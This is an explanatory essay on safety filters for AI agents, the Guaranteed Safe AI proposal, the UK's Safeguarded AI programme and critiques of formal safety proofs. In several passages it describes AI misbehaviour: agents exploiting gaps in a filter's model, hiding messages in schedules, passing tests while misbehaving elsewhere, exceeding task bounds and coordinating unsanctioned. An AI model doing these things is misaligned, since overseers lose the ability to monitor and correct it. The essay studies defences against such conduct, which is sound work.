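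Embedded agents can also have trouble predicting their environments. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and build so as to prove it wrong, so no exact map can be right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related difficulty for AIXI. If AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, that environment is not among those it considers, and theorems that assume the true environment is included no longer apply. Two companies' filters could have a similar problem if each tried to predict the other's agent by simulating the other's filter, because neither simulation would ever finish.

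A filter can avoid these paradoxes by predicting only a bound on what the agent will do, because the agent can't falsify a bound that covers everything it is able to do. Reachability analysis uses such a bound when it assumes that the other aircraft may do anything within its physical limits. Self-reference is therefore a bigger problem for an agent that has to choose well than for a filter that only needs a bound. Emmy's lack of well-defined channels is more serious for the filter, because a bound on what comes through the known channels doesn't limit what comes through any others.

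### Searching for gaps in the model

A worst-case proof covers even a hostile controller, but only where the model is accurate. How often the agent ends up where the model is wrong depends on how it chooses its actions.

Suppose the filter's model still lists the file service's "archive" command as reversible, although it deletes files after thirty days, and the logs contain few uses of it. Someone asks the agent to free up storage. Deleting files requires confirmation and archiving doesn't, so the agent archives ten thousand files, and a month later they are gone. The agent meant no harm. A competent search found archiving because the model's mistake made it look like the easiest way to do the job.

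A more careful search makes this more likely. Suppose that one in 100,000 randomly drawn plans exploits a gap in the model, and that such plans look better to the agent than all others. If the agent draws plans independently and picks the best, its chance of exploiting the gap is:

| Plans compared | Chance of exploiting the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

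Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a case of *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. In the *extremal* form, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer matches the goal. Weak optimisation may never reach those cases, so tests with a weaker agent may not reveal the problem. In the *adversarial* form, another agent deliberately manipulates the measure and has a reason to wait until the tests are over.

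OpenAI reports that as its agents used more reasoning effort, some pursued increasingly risky strategies outside the bounds of their tasks. This fits the argument, but agents presumably spend the most effort on the hardest tasks, so task difficulty may also have contributed.

One remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *quantilization*, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, for example those of experienced employees, and the agent picks at random from the fraction f that scores best. If the average error over the whole distribution is at most c, the average error in the chosen fraction is at most

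c/f

because in the worst case all of the error is concentrated there. With c at one in 100,000 and f at one in 1,000, the bound is 1%, the same as for the agent that compares 1,000 plans. Choosing from the best tenth lowers it to one in 10,000.

Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate c. They also note that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. The bound also depends on how the agent chooses, which a safety filter can't determine from a single proposed action, so the filter's guarantee would no longer hold for every controller.

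Baheri and Wei's method protects against some gaps in the logs without restricting the agent's search. It assumes that an action missing from the logs will have the worst outcome on the engineer's list, so an agent gains nothing by looking for untested actions. The archive command passes the filter because that list is wrong. Better optimisation makes mistakes in the list more dangerous, while gaps in the logs mostly make the filter block more actions.

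### When stopping causes the harm

A filter that blocks an action has to do something else instead. Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always safe if no harm has occurred yet. Pandya and colleagues start from a counterexample in which a car is approaching an obstacle at high speed and the AI system that should steer it refuses to act. Because refusing causes the crash, their filter has a recovery policy.

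The office agent can get into the same position. Suppose it is switching the company to a new insurer and has just cancelled the old policy. The new insurer asks for a document that the agent is not allowed to send, so the filter halts the agent, leaving the company uninsured until someone notices.

Here the agent could have bought the new policy before cancelling the old one. The company would pay for both policies for a few days, but the agent could stop at any point without leaving the company uninsured. Engineers can arrange many tasks this way, and databases have long grouped changes so that either all take effect or none do.

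Some tasks have no such order. A supplier may threaten to end a contract unless the company answers its offer by midnight. The agent isn't allowed to accept the offer, but the company will lose the supplier if nobody replies. Halting hands the problem to a person, who needs time to understand it. If that takes an hour, halting is safe at 10 p.m. but not at 11:30. The hour corresponds to the car's stopping distance, so the safe set has to exclude states with less than an hour left.

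A recovery policy could negotiate with the supplier, but it would need a lot of information about the dispute. Full braking is the same manoeuvre on every road, but an open-ended agent may need a different recovery for each task, including tasks nobody has foreseen.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest options between full autonomy and a halt. Their operational layer sets an *autonomy envelope*: a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and tools, and a maximum time before the next checkpoint. If conditions get worse, the layer narrows the envelope. The office agent might then be barred from accepting offers but still allowed to ask for an extension. This gives the company more options, but someone still has to show that at least one of them is safe in each situation.

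Attackers can also exploit automatic halting. If forbidden instructions hidden in an invoice can halt the agent, a fraudster could send one to stop payroll on payday.

### Many tasks

A risk that is acceptable once may not be acceptable ten thousand times. If each task carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 10,000 tasks is

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

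Baheri and Wei's certificate covers one task of at most T steps. If every task starts from the certified state and their assumptions continue to hold, the chance of any harm in N tasks is at most

δ + Nε

where ε is the bound for one task and δ is the chance that the logs were unrepresentative. The company incurs δ only once, because every task relies on the same logs. To keep Nε at 5% over 10,000 tasks, ε has to be 5 in a million, or 200 times smaller than 1 in 1,000. The width of the confidence sets shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so where that width determines the bound, the company would need about 40,000 times as much data.

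Testing may not reveal risks this small. Chan reports that Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If every run had carried that risk, a test of 3,000 runs would have had a 94% chance of finding no incidents. But the runs differed, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular kind of test.

The tasks may also fail together. Suppose the only risk is a software fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and would make all 10,000 tasks harmful. The chance of any harm is then only 0.1%. The expected number of harms is still ten, the same as with independent tasks, but either all 10,000 tasks cause harm or none do.

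Risk doesn't accumulate this way under worst-case guarantees, because a spending limit that holds for every payment also holds for the ten-thousandth. Companies therefore have good reason to use such limits for harms they can't tolerate even once, and to accept probabilistic bounds only for harms they can repair.

The assumptions may stop being true over a long period. Sheth and colleagues warn that if a system keeps developing new goals, a guarantee about its alignment becomes outdated. Bensalem and colleagues want contracts whose guarantees weaken only slightly when an assumption is slightly violated. This requires a measure of how much two behaviours differ. Engineers have such measures for time and speed, but nobody has a suitable one for the meaning of an agent's plans.

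### Many filters and many agents

Adding a second filter helps less if both filters make the same mistakes. Two independent filters that each miss 1% of dangerous actions will both miss one in 10,000. If both use the same language model as a judge, they may miss the same 1%.

Shared failures have the opposite effect in Bensalem and colleagues' architecture, where the run is safe only if all three layers hold. Their simplest lower bound is

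p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

which needs no assumption about independence. With each layer at 99%, it gives 97%. If the layers always fail together, the true figure is 99%. Bensalem and colleagues are therefore right that shared failures make their bound too cautious, but an engineer who adds a filter as a backup can't rely on that.

Two agents that are each safe alone can also cause harm together. Suppose they share a bank account that holds $18,000 and must never fall below $10,000. Each agent's safety filter reads the $18,000 balance and approves a payment of $6,000. Both payments go through, leaving $6,000. Each filter would have been correct if only its own agent could use the account.

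The company can give each agent $4,000 of the available money. The proof for each filter then assumes that the other agent will spend no more than its share, and guarantees the same for the filter's own agent. Together, the two proofs show that the balance stays at or above the minimum. Engineers call this *assume-guarantee reasoning*. It works well for money because a shared budget is easy to divide.

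Bensalem and colleagues describe agents that lead another agent to a false conclusion by sending it selected facts, even though no single message is openly malicious. Their architecture checks whether a human has authorised a plan but does not certify messages between agents. They propose adding a layer that would trace every instruction back to a verified person, and consider this the most important extension of their work. This layer could stop an agent from acting on another agent's unauthorised orders, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a misleading selection of facts, because it would trace only instructions.

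Incentives can cause trouble even without deception. Sheth and colleagues argue that agents who don't want to hurt anyone can end up in situations where each has to harm others. Their argument is about systems that keep producing novelty, but two ordinary purchasing agents could do something similar. If each orders extra stock because it expects the other to, they may create the shortage they were trying to avoid, even though every order stays within its limit.

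An engineer proving something about a group of agents also has to know which agents belong to it. OpenAI found that agents meant to work independently had shared discoveries and coordinated their efforts. A separate proof for each agent would have depended on the assumption that they couldn't do this.

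## What does Guaranteed Safe AI propose?

Guaranteed Safe AI is the most ambitious plan for extending safety proofs from cars and aircraft to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave this name to a family of proposals that share three components. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the paper's 17 authors.

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
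- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is right.

The car's proof already had all three components. Its world model was the equation for its speed, with braking between 4 and 5 metres per second per second. Its specification was the failure set, and the verifier had to check that d − v²/8 is a valid barrier function. Choosing the state is part of building the world model, so it isn't a separate component.

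The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A filter that counts transfers but leaves out the payroll spreadsheet doesn't meet this requirement.

A specification can express more than a failure set. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives an example that amounts to

P(the AI's actions harm someone whom inaction would have spared) < 1/10,000

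This rule compares two runs, which a monitor of the live system cannot do. A world model can simulate both runs with the same weather and other chance events. However, as with side-effect penalties, inaction can be a bad baseline. For example, the rule ignores any injury to a passenger who would also have been hurt if the AI system had stopped steering.

### Letting AI search for the proof

The hard part of using a barrier function is finding one. Guaranteed Safe AI proposes that AI systems do this search, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. A sound checker rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust the system that found the proof.

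In Dalrymple's plan, some advanced AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change. Others search for proofs, which may take the form of barrier functions. A training process then turns a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify, and the operators deploy it only if the checker accepts a proof about it. Dalrymple calls the resulting safeguard a *gatekeeper*.

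The checker does not test whether the world model is true, so it would accept a valid proof that relied on the mistake about the "archive" command. People therefore have to understand the world model well enough to find such mistakes, even if AI wrote most of it.

A capable system might also hide information in a solution that passes the check. Suppose 1,024 delivery schedules all satisfy the specification. By choosing among them, the system can send a ten-bit message to another AI system that sees the schedule. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the verifier also require a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have only one acceptable solution, but designers can add rules for choosing among the acceptable ones.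 Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

### How strong each component can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Component | Counterpart in control theory | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Dynamics and disturbances | 0: no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
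| Specification | Failure set | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Safety proof | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a method that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier quantifies how much of the state space a finite test leaves uncovered, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure.

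The methods already described for robots and language-model agents fall at different levels on these scales. The latent world models that Nakamura and colleagues trained on robot images are close to level 1, a trained black-box simulator. Ray's language-model judges correspond to level 2 for specifications, where a black-box system interprets a rule in ordinary language. Moon and Varshney's proofs about agent software arguably reach the top level for world models, because they hold whatever happens outside the program. This is possible only because their rules concern the program's own commands, so a proof at that level could not show that a supplier will stay calm after reading an email.

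A system can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety under all of them, as reachability analysis does with disturbances.

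They also show how to allow for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. But the calculation requires knowing ε, which may rise when a capable agent's search finds gaps in the model.

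Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be impossible if nobody could model the world accurately enough. But this does not show that the world can be modeled well enough for a safety proof. An agent can succeed with a model that is accurate for one course of action, while a safety proof needs limits on what happens under every permitted course of action. The agent's model may also be encoded in a neural network that no expert can audit.

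### Keeping the system recoverable

Even with a good world model, engineers still have to specify what counts as safe. Ammann's main suggestion is to require that a trusted backup can always recover the system, so that engineers need not define everything the AI ought to do.

In the older *simplex architecture*, an unverified advanced controller runs the machine, and control can switch to a backup that engineers have proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof about the backup. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) Engineers can then use backups that work well but are hard to verify. In one case study, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions with each other even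 though the controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

The arrangement can work like this at each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. A checking program works out every state the action could lead to under the assumed disturbances.
3. The backup supplies a plan for bringing the system from there to a condition it can keep safe indefinitely, and the program checks this plan.
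4. If the plan works, the action goes ahead and the program stores the plan. Otherwise, the program rejects the action and carries out the plan it stored at the previous step.

The system must start with a working plan. After that it always has one, by the same reasoning as in Hsu and colleagues' theorem about safety filters.

An invented island, for example, gets its electricity from wind farms, a large battery and a gas plant. Wind power can fall short of demand by up to 600 megawatts, and the battery makes up the difference. A failure is a blackout, which happens if the battery runs out during a shortfall. Every five minutes, an AI system decides how much battery power to sell to the mainland, up to 600 megawatts. The backup stops all sales and starts the gas plant, which takes ten minutes to start and then supplies 600 megawatts for as long as it has fuel.

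A full shortfall drains 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in those ten minutes, so the backup works only if it takes over while the battery still holds at least that much. This reserve corresponds to the car's stopping distance. In each five-minute step, selling at full power uses 50 MWh, and the worst shortfall uses another 50 MWh.

| Charge now | AI system's proposal | Lowest possible charge after five minutes | Decision |
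|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MWh | Sell 600 MW | 150 MWh | Accept |
| 150 MWh | Sell 600 MW | 50 MWh | Reject and start the backup |
| 150 MWh | Sell nothing | 100 MWh | Accept |

In the second case, the backup takes over with 150 MWh, and at least 50 are left when the gas plant starts supplying power.

The check covers only the next 15 minutes, five with the AI system in charge and ten with the backup, so it doesn't require predicting what the system will try to do tomorrow. Ammann uses this architecture to answer the objection that short guarantees are useless, arguing that renewing one at every step can protect the system for as long as the assumptions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for whole deployments, with approval that expires after a fixed time unless the verifier renews it.

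Ammann is right that the island's engineers don't have to define good trading or good intentions, but they still have to define a blackout, limit the possible shortfall and provide a backup that works. If the gas plant fails to start one time in fifty, each handover during a long shortfall carries a 2% risk of a blackout. If the AI system also schedules the plant's maintenance, it might take the plant out of service, so the state has to include whether the plant is available.

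Recoverability helps much less with the office agent's misleading answer about a supplier, because the manager may sign a contract before anyone corrects her false belief.

### The scope that defenders concede

Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and where small differences do not quickly grow into large ones. It is less suitable where results depend on individual people whose behaviour does not average out.

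Variations in demand among the island's customers average out. Suppose a million households each use one kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of one kilowatt, and make their choices independently. Their total demand averages 1,000 megawatts, with a standard deviation of only one megawatt. A cold evening makes their choices correlated, but engineers can include the temperature in the model. The office agent may deal with a single supplier, in which case it can't rely on averaging.

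Ammann describes the approach as high-security containment that still lets people get useful information out of an advanced AI system. It also does not try to change the system's goals. It is meant for systems that might manipulate people, copy themselves to other computers or improve themselves, but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This upper limit makes sense because a system that exploited new physical principles could act in ways the world model leaves out.

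Some specifications can avoid hard definitions by being cautious. Ammann suggests testing whether a virus could infect people by modelling every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing lets the virus into a cell, the virus passes. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the wider defence she would build on it is beyond current capabilities.

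Dalrymple's route to generality is to build many narrow applications with the same tools. The method would be general, but each product would handle only a particular kind of task. An office with a thousand such products would still lack one for any task outside their scope. AI tools might build the missing product quickly, but an expert would have to audit its world model before the agent could start. The products can also affect one another. Dalrymple notes that a lockdown during an epidemic changes demand for electricity, so the models of the epidemic and the grid must be compatible.

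### Two proposals from control theory

Bajcsy and Fisac's "Human-AI Safety" addresses a conversation with one person, a case that Ammann leaves out. In their example of the child and the metal bowl, the harm depends on what the child does after the chatbot's advice. They therefore treat the person's responses as part of the dynamics and propose that a safety filter search for advice that avoids harm under the responses the person might plausibly make.

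Pandya and colleagues tested this idea by having their text filter, ReGuard, advise a simulated driver, and the results were mixed. Under Guaranteed Safe AI, experts would write or audit a model of the driver, while a filter like ReGuard learns from simulated conversations. Learning makes open-ended language easier to handle, but it provides no model for anyone to inspect.

The 2025 position paper *Out of Control* argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. It proposes a stack of layers, from physical hardware up to social institutions, and considers what people can measure and control at each layer and how the layers fit together. This could help engineers see which layer a guarantee covers. Each layer would still need its own model of the dynamics and definition of failure, which are hardest to specify for the social layers.

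### The British test of the idea

The main funded test of Guaranteed Safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the original plan, Dalrymple set out to challenge three claims:

1. Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.
2. Even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive.
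3. Even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead.

The programme would counter the first claim by building tools for writing models and checking proofs. It would counter the second by training a controller for a complex simulated system that had proven limits on its risk and also outperformed uncertified rivals. It would counter the third by having an organisation use such a system in its real operations. One suggested demonstration was balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple also hoped for an international consensus that the most powerful AI should operate only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

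By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

The programme changed course that November. Dalrymple had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning work, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million. He explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear anyway. He had already considered it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall.

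ARIA later cancelled the second round of applications in physical industries as well and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says that rapid progress had falsified a hypothesis behind the original plan, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The plan had been to offer companies guarded access to AI instead of a general-purpose chat service. Guarded access reduces the risk much less if anyone can also get a powerful unguarded model.

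ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that Ammann took over as director in 2026 after Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. She thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society's systems more resilient. Controllers for physical systems remain a later goal, with a design that combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

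ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress and how companies release their models, not a failed proof, so none of this shows that safety proofs for AI controllers are impossible. But the programme stopped the work meant to test the second claim before its main phase. It also dropped the planned route to a real deployment, which would have tested the third. It therefore offers little evidence that a certified AI system could run a power grid better than existing methods, or that a grid operator would want one. The less hopeful view of gatekeepers is a setback for the plan to make guarantees a condition of using powerful AI, even if the mathematics works.

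Cybersecurity is also an easier place to begin. A program's code and the rules of its programming language are much closer to a complete world model than any description of a supplier is. Ammann cites HACMS, an American research programme in which formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Formal verification has historically required too much labour for large programs, but AI may now reduce it. Success would be strong evidence about verified software, but weaker evidence about agents in open-ended settings.

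ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. A further funding call opened on 4 September 2026, with a first deadline of 31 October, according to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. Teams will build security-critical software in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it. Each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

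The eight projects include work on containing AI agents. If this work succeeds, it could strengthen the boundary that failed in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, giving engineers better grounds for assuming that every action passes through a safety filter. They would still have to decide which actions the filter should allow.

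## What do alignment researchers conclude when they reject guarantees?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that mathematical proof will ever protect people from advanced AI. They name many of the same obstacles but draw very different conclusions about what to do. An objection can be correct even if the conclusion someone draws from it is wrong.

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds make the most direct case against guarantees. In a 2024 post, Dickson argues that formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a written specification, will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers his post. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing tool that he says about a million developers use, gave a short talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification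 and wants the field to keep working on it, but thinks that researchers claim too much for it in many papers.

### Four objections to safety proofs

Dickson's first premise is that proofs are about systems of symbols, not about the world. His example is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs, but they had no guarantee about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the program. Dickson adds that a physical model needs detailed data about starting conditions, and that this data is often unavailable.

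The premise is true of every guarantee, including the one for the car, but it doesn't show that a model can never be good enough. The point about starting conditions is weaker, because the car's filter needs only the distance, the speed and a range for the brakes, not the position of every atom. Ammann replies that complete data matter only for models that make exact predictions.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody can reason about a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training. Even a small model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can handle. Engineers could simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he considers such proofs irrelevant because rounding causes real faults. Ammann largely agrees with him about the weights, as does Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper and commented under her post.

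This objection rules out proofs about the agent's own network, but a safety filter such as Baheri and Wei's doesn't require such a proof. The objection does apply to filters that are themselves neural networks. ReGuard, the text filter that Pandya and colleagues trained, has about a billion weights, so proving that it never approves a dangerous action would run into the same difficulty.

Both critics also say that modelling is the hard part. Hatfield-Dodds sees a substantial gap at each step from the properties people want to the specification, from the specification to the program, and from the program to reality. He thinks Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Dickson expects AI to help much more with finding proofs than with modelling. He argues that if building good models requires superintelligence, they will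 come too late.

Ammann replies that AI assistants will soon help experts write models as well. As evidence, she cites AI theorem provers, whose success rate on one benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. But that is progress in finding proofs, which Dickson had already granted. Her other example, a research system called WorldCoder, is more relevant to writing models.

The modelling objection applies fully to safety filters, which need both a model of the system's dynamics and a defined set of failure states. Still, replacing one claim with another can make a problem easier. For example, a claim about collisions can be replaced with a claim about brakes, which a mechanic can check. Nobody has found a similar replacement for claims about how a supplier will react to an email.

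Finally, Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe that explicit, verified software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he expects people to keep using neural networks for them. He also thinks it is futile to build only tools that answer questions and never act, because anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying it out.

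A filter doesn't have to match the neural network's abilities, because it leaves the network in place. But the filter's world model is also explicit software, so the same difficulty applies to it. If nobody can write rules for composing a tactful email, nobody is likely to write rules that predict how its reader will react. A proof about a filter also doesn't help when someone runs the same network without the filter.

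Dickson also asks how an outsider could know that a proof describes the machine they are dealing with. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. The problem matters more to a customer who deals with another company's agent over the internet than to a company that runs its own filter.

Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson both criticize formal verification in general, and Hatfield-Dodds never mentions barrier functions, reachability analysis or shields. Defenders of guarantees brought filters and backup controllers into the dispute in their replies. It is hard to find a laboratory's safety plan or research agenda from 2025 or 2026 that weighs these control methods and rejects them. The laboratories may doubt the methods or may not have considered them. Hatfield-Dodds says he speaks for himself and not for his employer.

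### Can a DNA synthesiser be provably safe?

The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA to order. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) consider terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus and then hire a laboratory to make its DNA. They claim proofs could stop this attack at every stage. An AI system that designs biochemicals would synthesise only what was "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would run only with a proof of safety.

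Hatfield-Dodds says a safety proof that covers effects on the human body would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that the proof would have to include quantum chemistry. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate an entire human body for years. He notes that a leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

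Ammann responds by proposing a narrower test of whether any viral protein could get a virus into a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, so Ammann would have researchers develop antibodies against the proteins it flags and refuse synthesis only when they can't find one.

To support a guarantee, a test has to cover every route to harm, although Ammann is right that a cautious test doesn't need to simulate a whole body. Influenza attaches to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that contained only proteins could miss it. A gene for a bacterial toxin can kill people without any virus, and a plant disease can cause a famine. Engineers can add each of these routes to the failure set only if someone thinks of it.

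In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro writes that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would only check that an order was on the list. He says he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" a system that works out which sequences are safe for humans. Under their proposal, the safety problem would be to stop an AI system from getting around the check.

That proposal is much more modest than the 2023 passage, which mentions no list and would require designs to be provably safe for humans. The critics read that passage fairly. But the modest version is feasible, because comparing two sequences by computer requires no knowledge of biology. If, as Omohundro says, today's machines let anybody make anything, it would also be a real improvement.

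The board would still need the biological knowledge that the critics say is missing. Researchers often want new sequences, and there are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters, so a list of approved sequences would exclude almost all of them, harmless or not. The board would also have to consider what people could assemble from approved pieces. Ammann's plan allows for this by analysing every sequence that someone could make from them with ordinary laboratory work.

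| Version | What has to be checked | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper | The design is safe for humans | Nobody knows enough biology to prove it |
| Ammann's test | No viral protein gets the virus into a human cell | Harm by other routes, and ways into the cell that the model omits |
| Omohundro's later version | The sequence is on an approved list | Whether the board was right, and what people assemble afterwards |

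### Test and model threats instead

Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers do threat modelling directly, asking what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. This makes sense for threats that nobody can formalise, such as a misleading answer about a supplier. But threat modelling is also the first step in building a filter, because an engineer has to know the threats before writing down the failure set. If overspending is one of the threats, the company can then set a limit at the bank. His conclusion therefore follows only for some threats.

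Testing can't replace that limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that if a checker examines finitely many inputs and approves every system that behaves correctly on them, it will approve some system that misbehaves on other inputs. The proof constructs a system that behaves well only on the inputs the checker examines. For example, if a company always uses the same 1,000 test prompts, an agent could pass every one and still misbehave on the next prompt it receives.

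The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not that real agents behave this way. Drawing secret tests at random makes this behavior harder. A thousand tests without a failure would then put the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for situations like the tests. An agent that can tell a test from real work could still pass every test, whereas the bank's limit would stop it from overspending in both.

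A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. The commenter also argues that a real guarantee would make monitoring a running system pointless. This is a mistake, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when one of them fails.

A more serious complaint in the comment is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about powerful AI in general when asked why guarantees matter. Evidence that a power grid can be made safe doesn't show that the office agent can. Another commenter thought the term "vaporware" was unfair so soon after the 2024 paper, since funded projects would provide tests. ARIA has since dropped the work meant to provide one of the most relevant tests, a certified controller that outperforms uncertified rivals.

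In the same discussion, one person who works on Guaranteed Safe AI compares it to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer of protection has holes that other layers cover. The commenter concedes that this makes "guaranteed" a misleading name. Even so, a layer can set a firm limit, which tests do not. For example, a bank limit of $500 a day caps the office agent's spending at $182,500 a year however badly the agent behaves, though it does not prevent the agent from leaking customers' addresses.

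### Work on the AI's goals

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *capability control*, which limits what an AI system can do, and *motivation selection*, which tries to give it acceptable goals. A safety filter is a form of capability control. It permits everything outside its failure set, so the agent's goals determine what happens outside that set.

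This is a good reason to work on goals. Ammann agrees that Guaranteed Safe AI, which doesn't change an advanced system's goals, doesn't solve all of AI risk. Better goals would also leave fewer dangerous actions for the filter to catch. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous actions and an agent attempts 1,000 a year, about ten will get through. If training reduces the attempts to 20 a year, the expected number falls to one every five years.

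That calculation assumes the filter still misses the same share of attempts. An agent that has learned where the filter's gaps are might make only 20 attempts and succeed every time. Training that removes only the clumsy attempts would look successful in tests but achieve much less in practice.

Work on goals doesn't remove the need for filters, because trained goals still leave some risk. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a paper that found hostile prompts can still bring out unwanted behaviour that training has reduced but not eliminated. An agent with good intentions can also make honest mistakes, as the office agent did when it archived ten thousand files. Reliable backups would have limited that damage whatever the agent's goals were.

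### Do not build agents that nobody can control

Some researchers draw the more drastic conclusion that people should not build highly capable general agents at all, because controlling them is mathematically impossible. The usual argument for impossibility comes from the theory of computation.

The argument starts with the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first to get a prediction about its own behavior, then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

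Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a program will harm people. Take any program T with any input I, and build a new program that

1. runs T on I in isolation, so that T itself can't hurt anyone, and
2. then carries out an action that harms people.

The new program harms people exactly when T stops. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

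The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. By this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can always tell which are which. According to the survey, this means nobody can contain a superintelligence by recognising its harmful intent in advance.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof holds only for arbitrary programs. But choosing one particular AI system doesn't automatically avoid the problem, because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program it receives as input. A perfect checker for that one system would therefore still have to handle every program.

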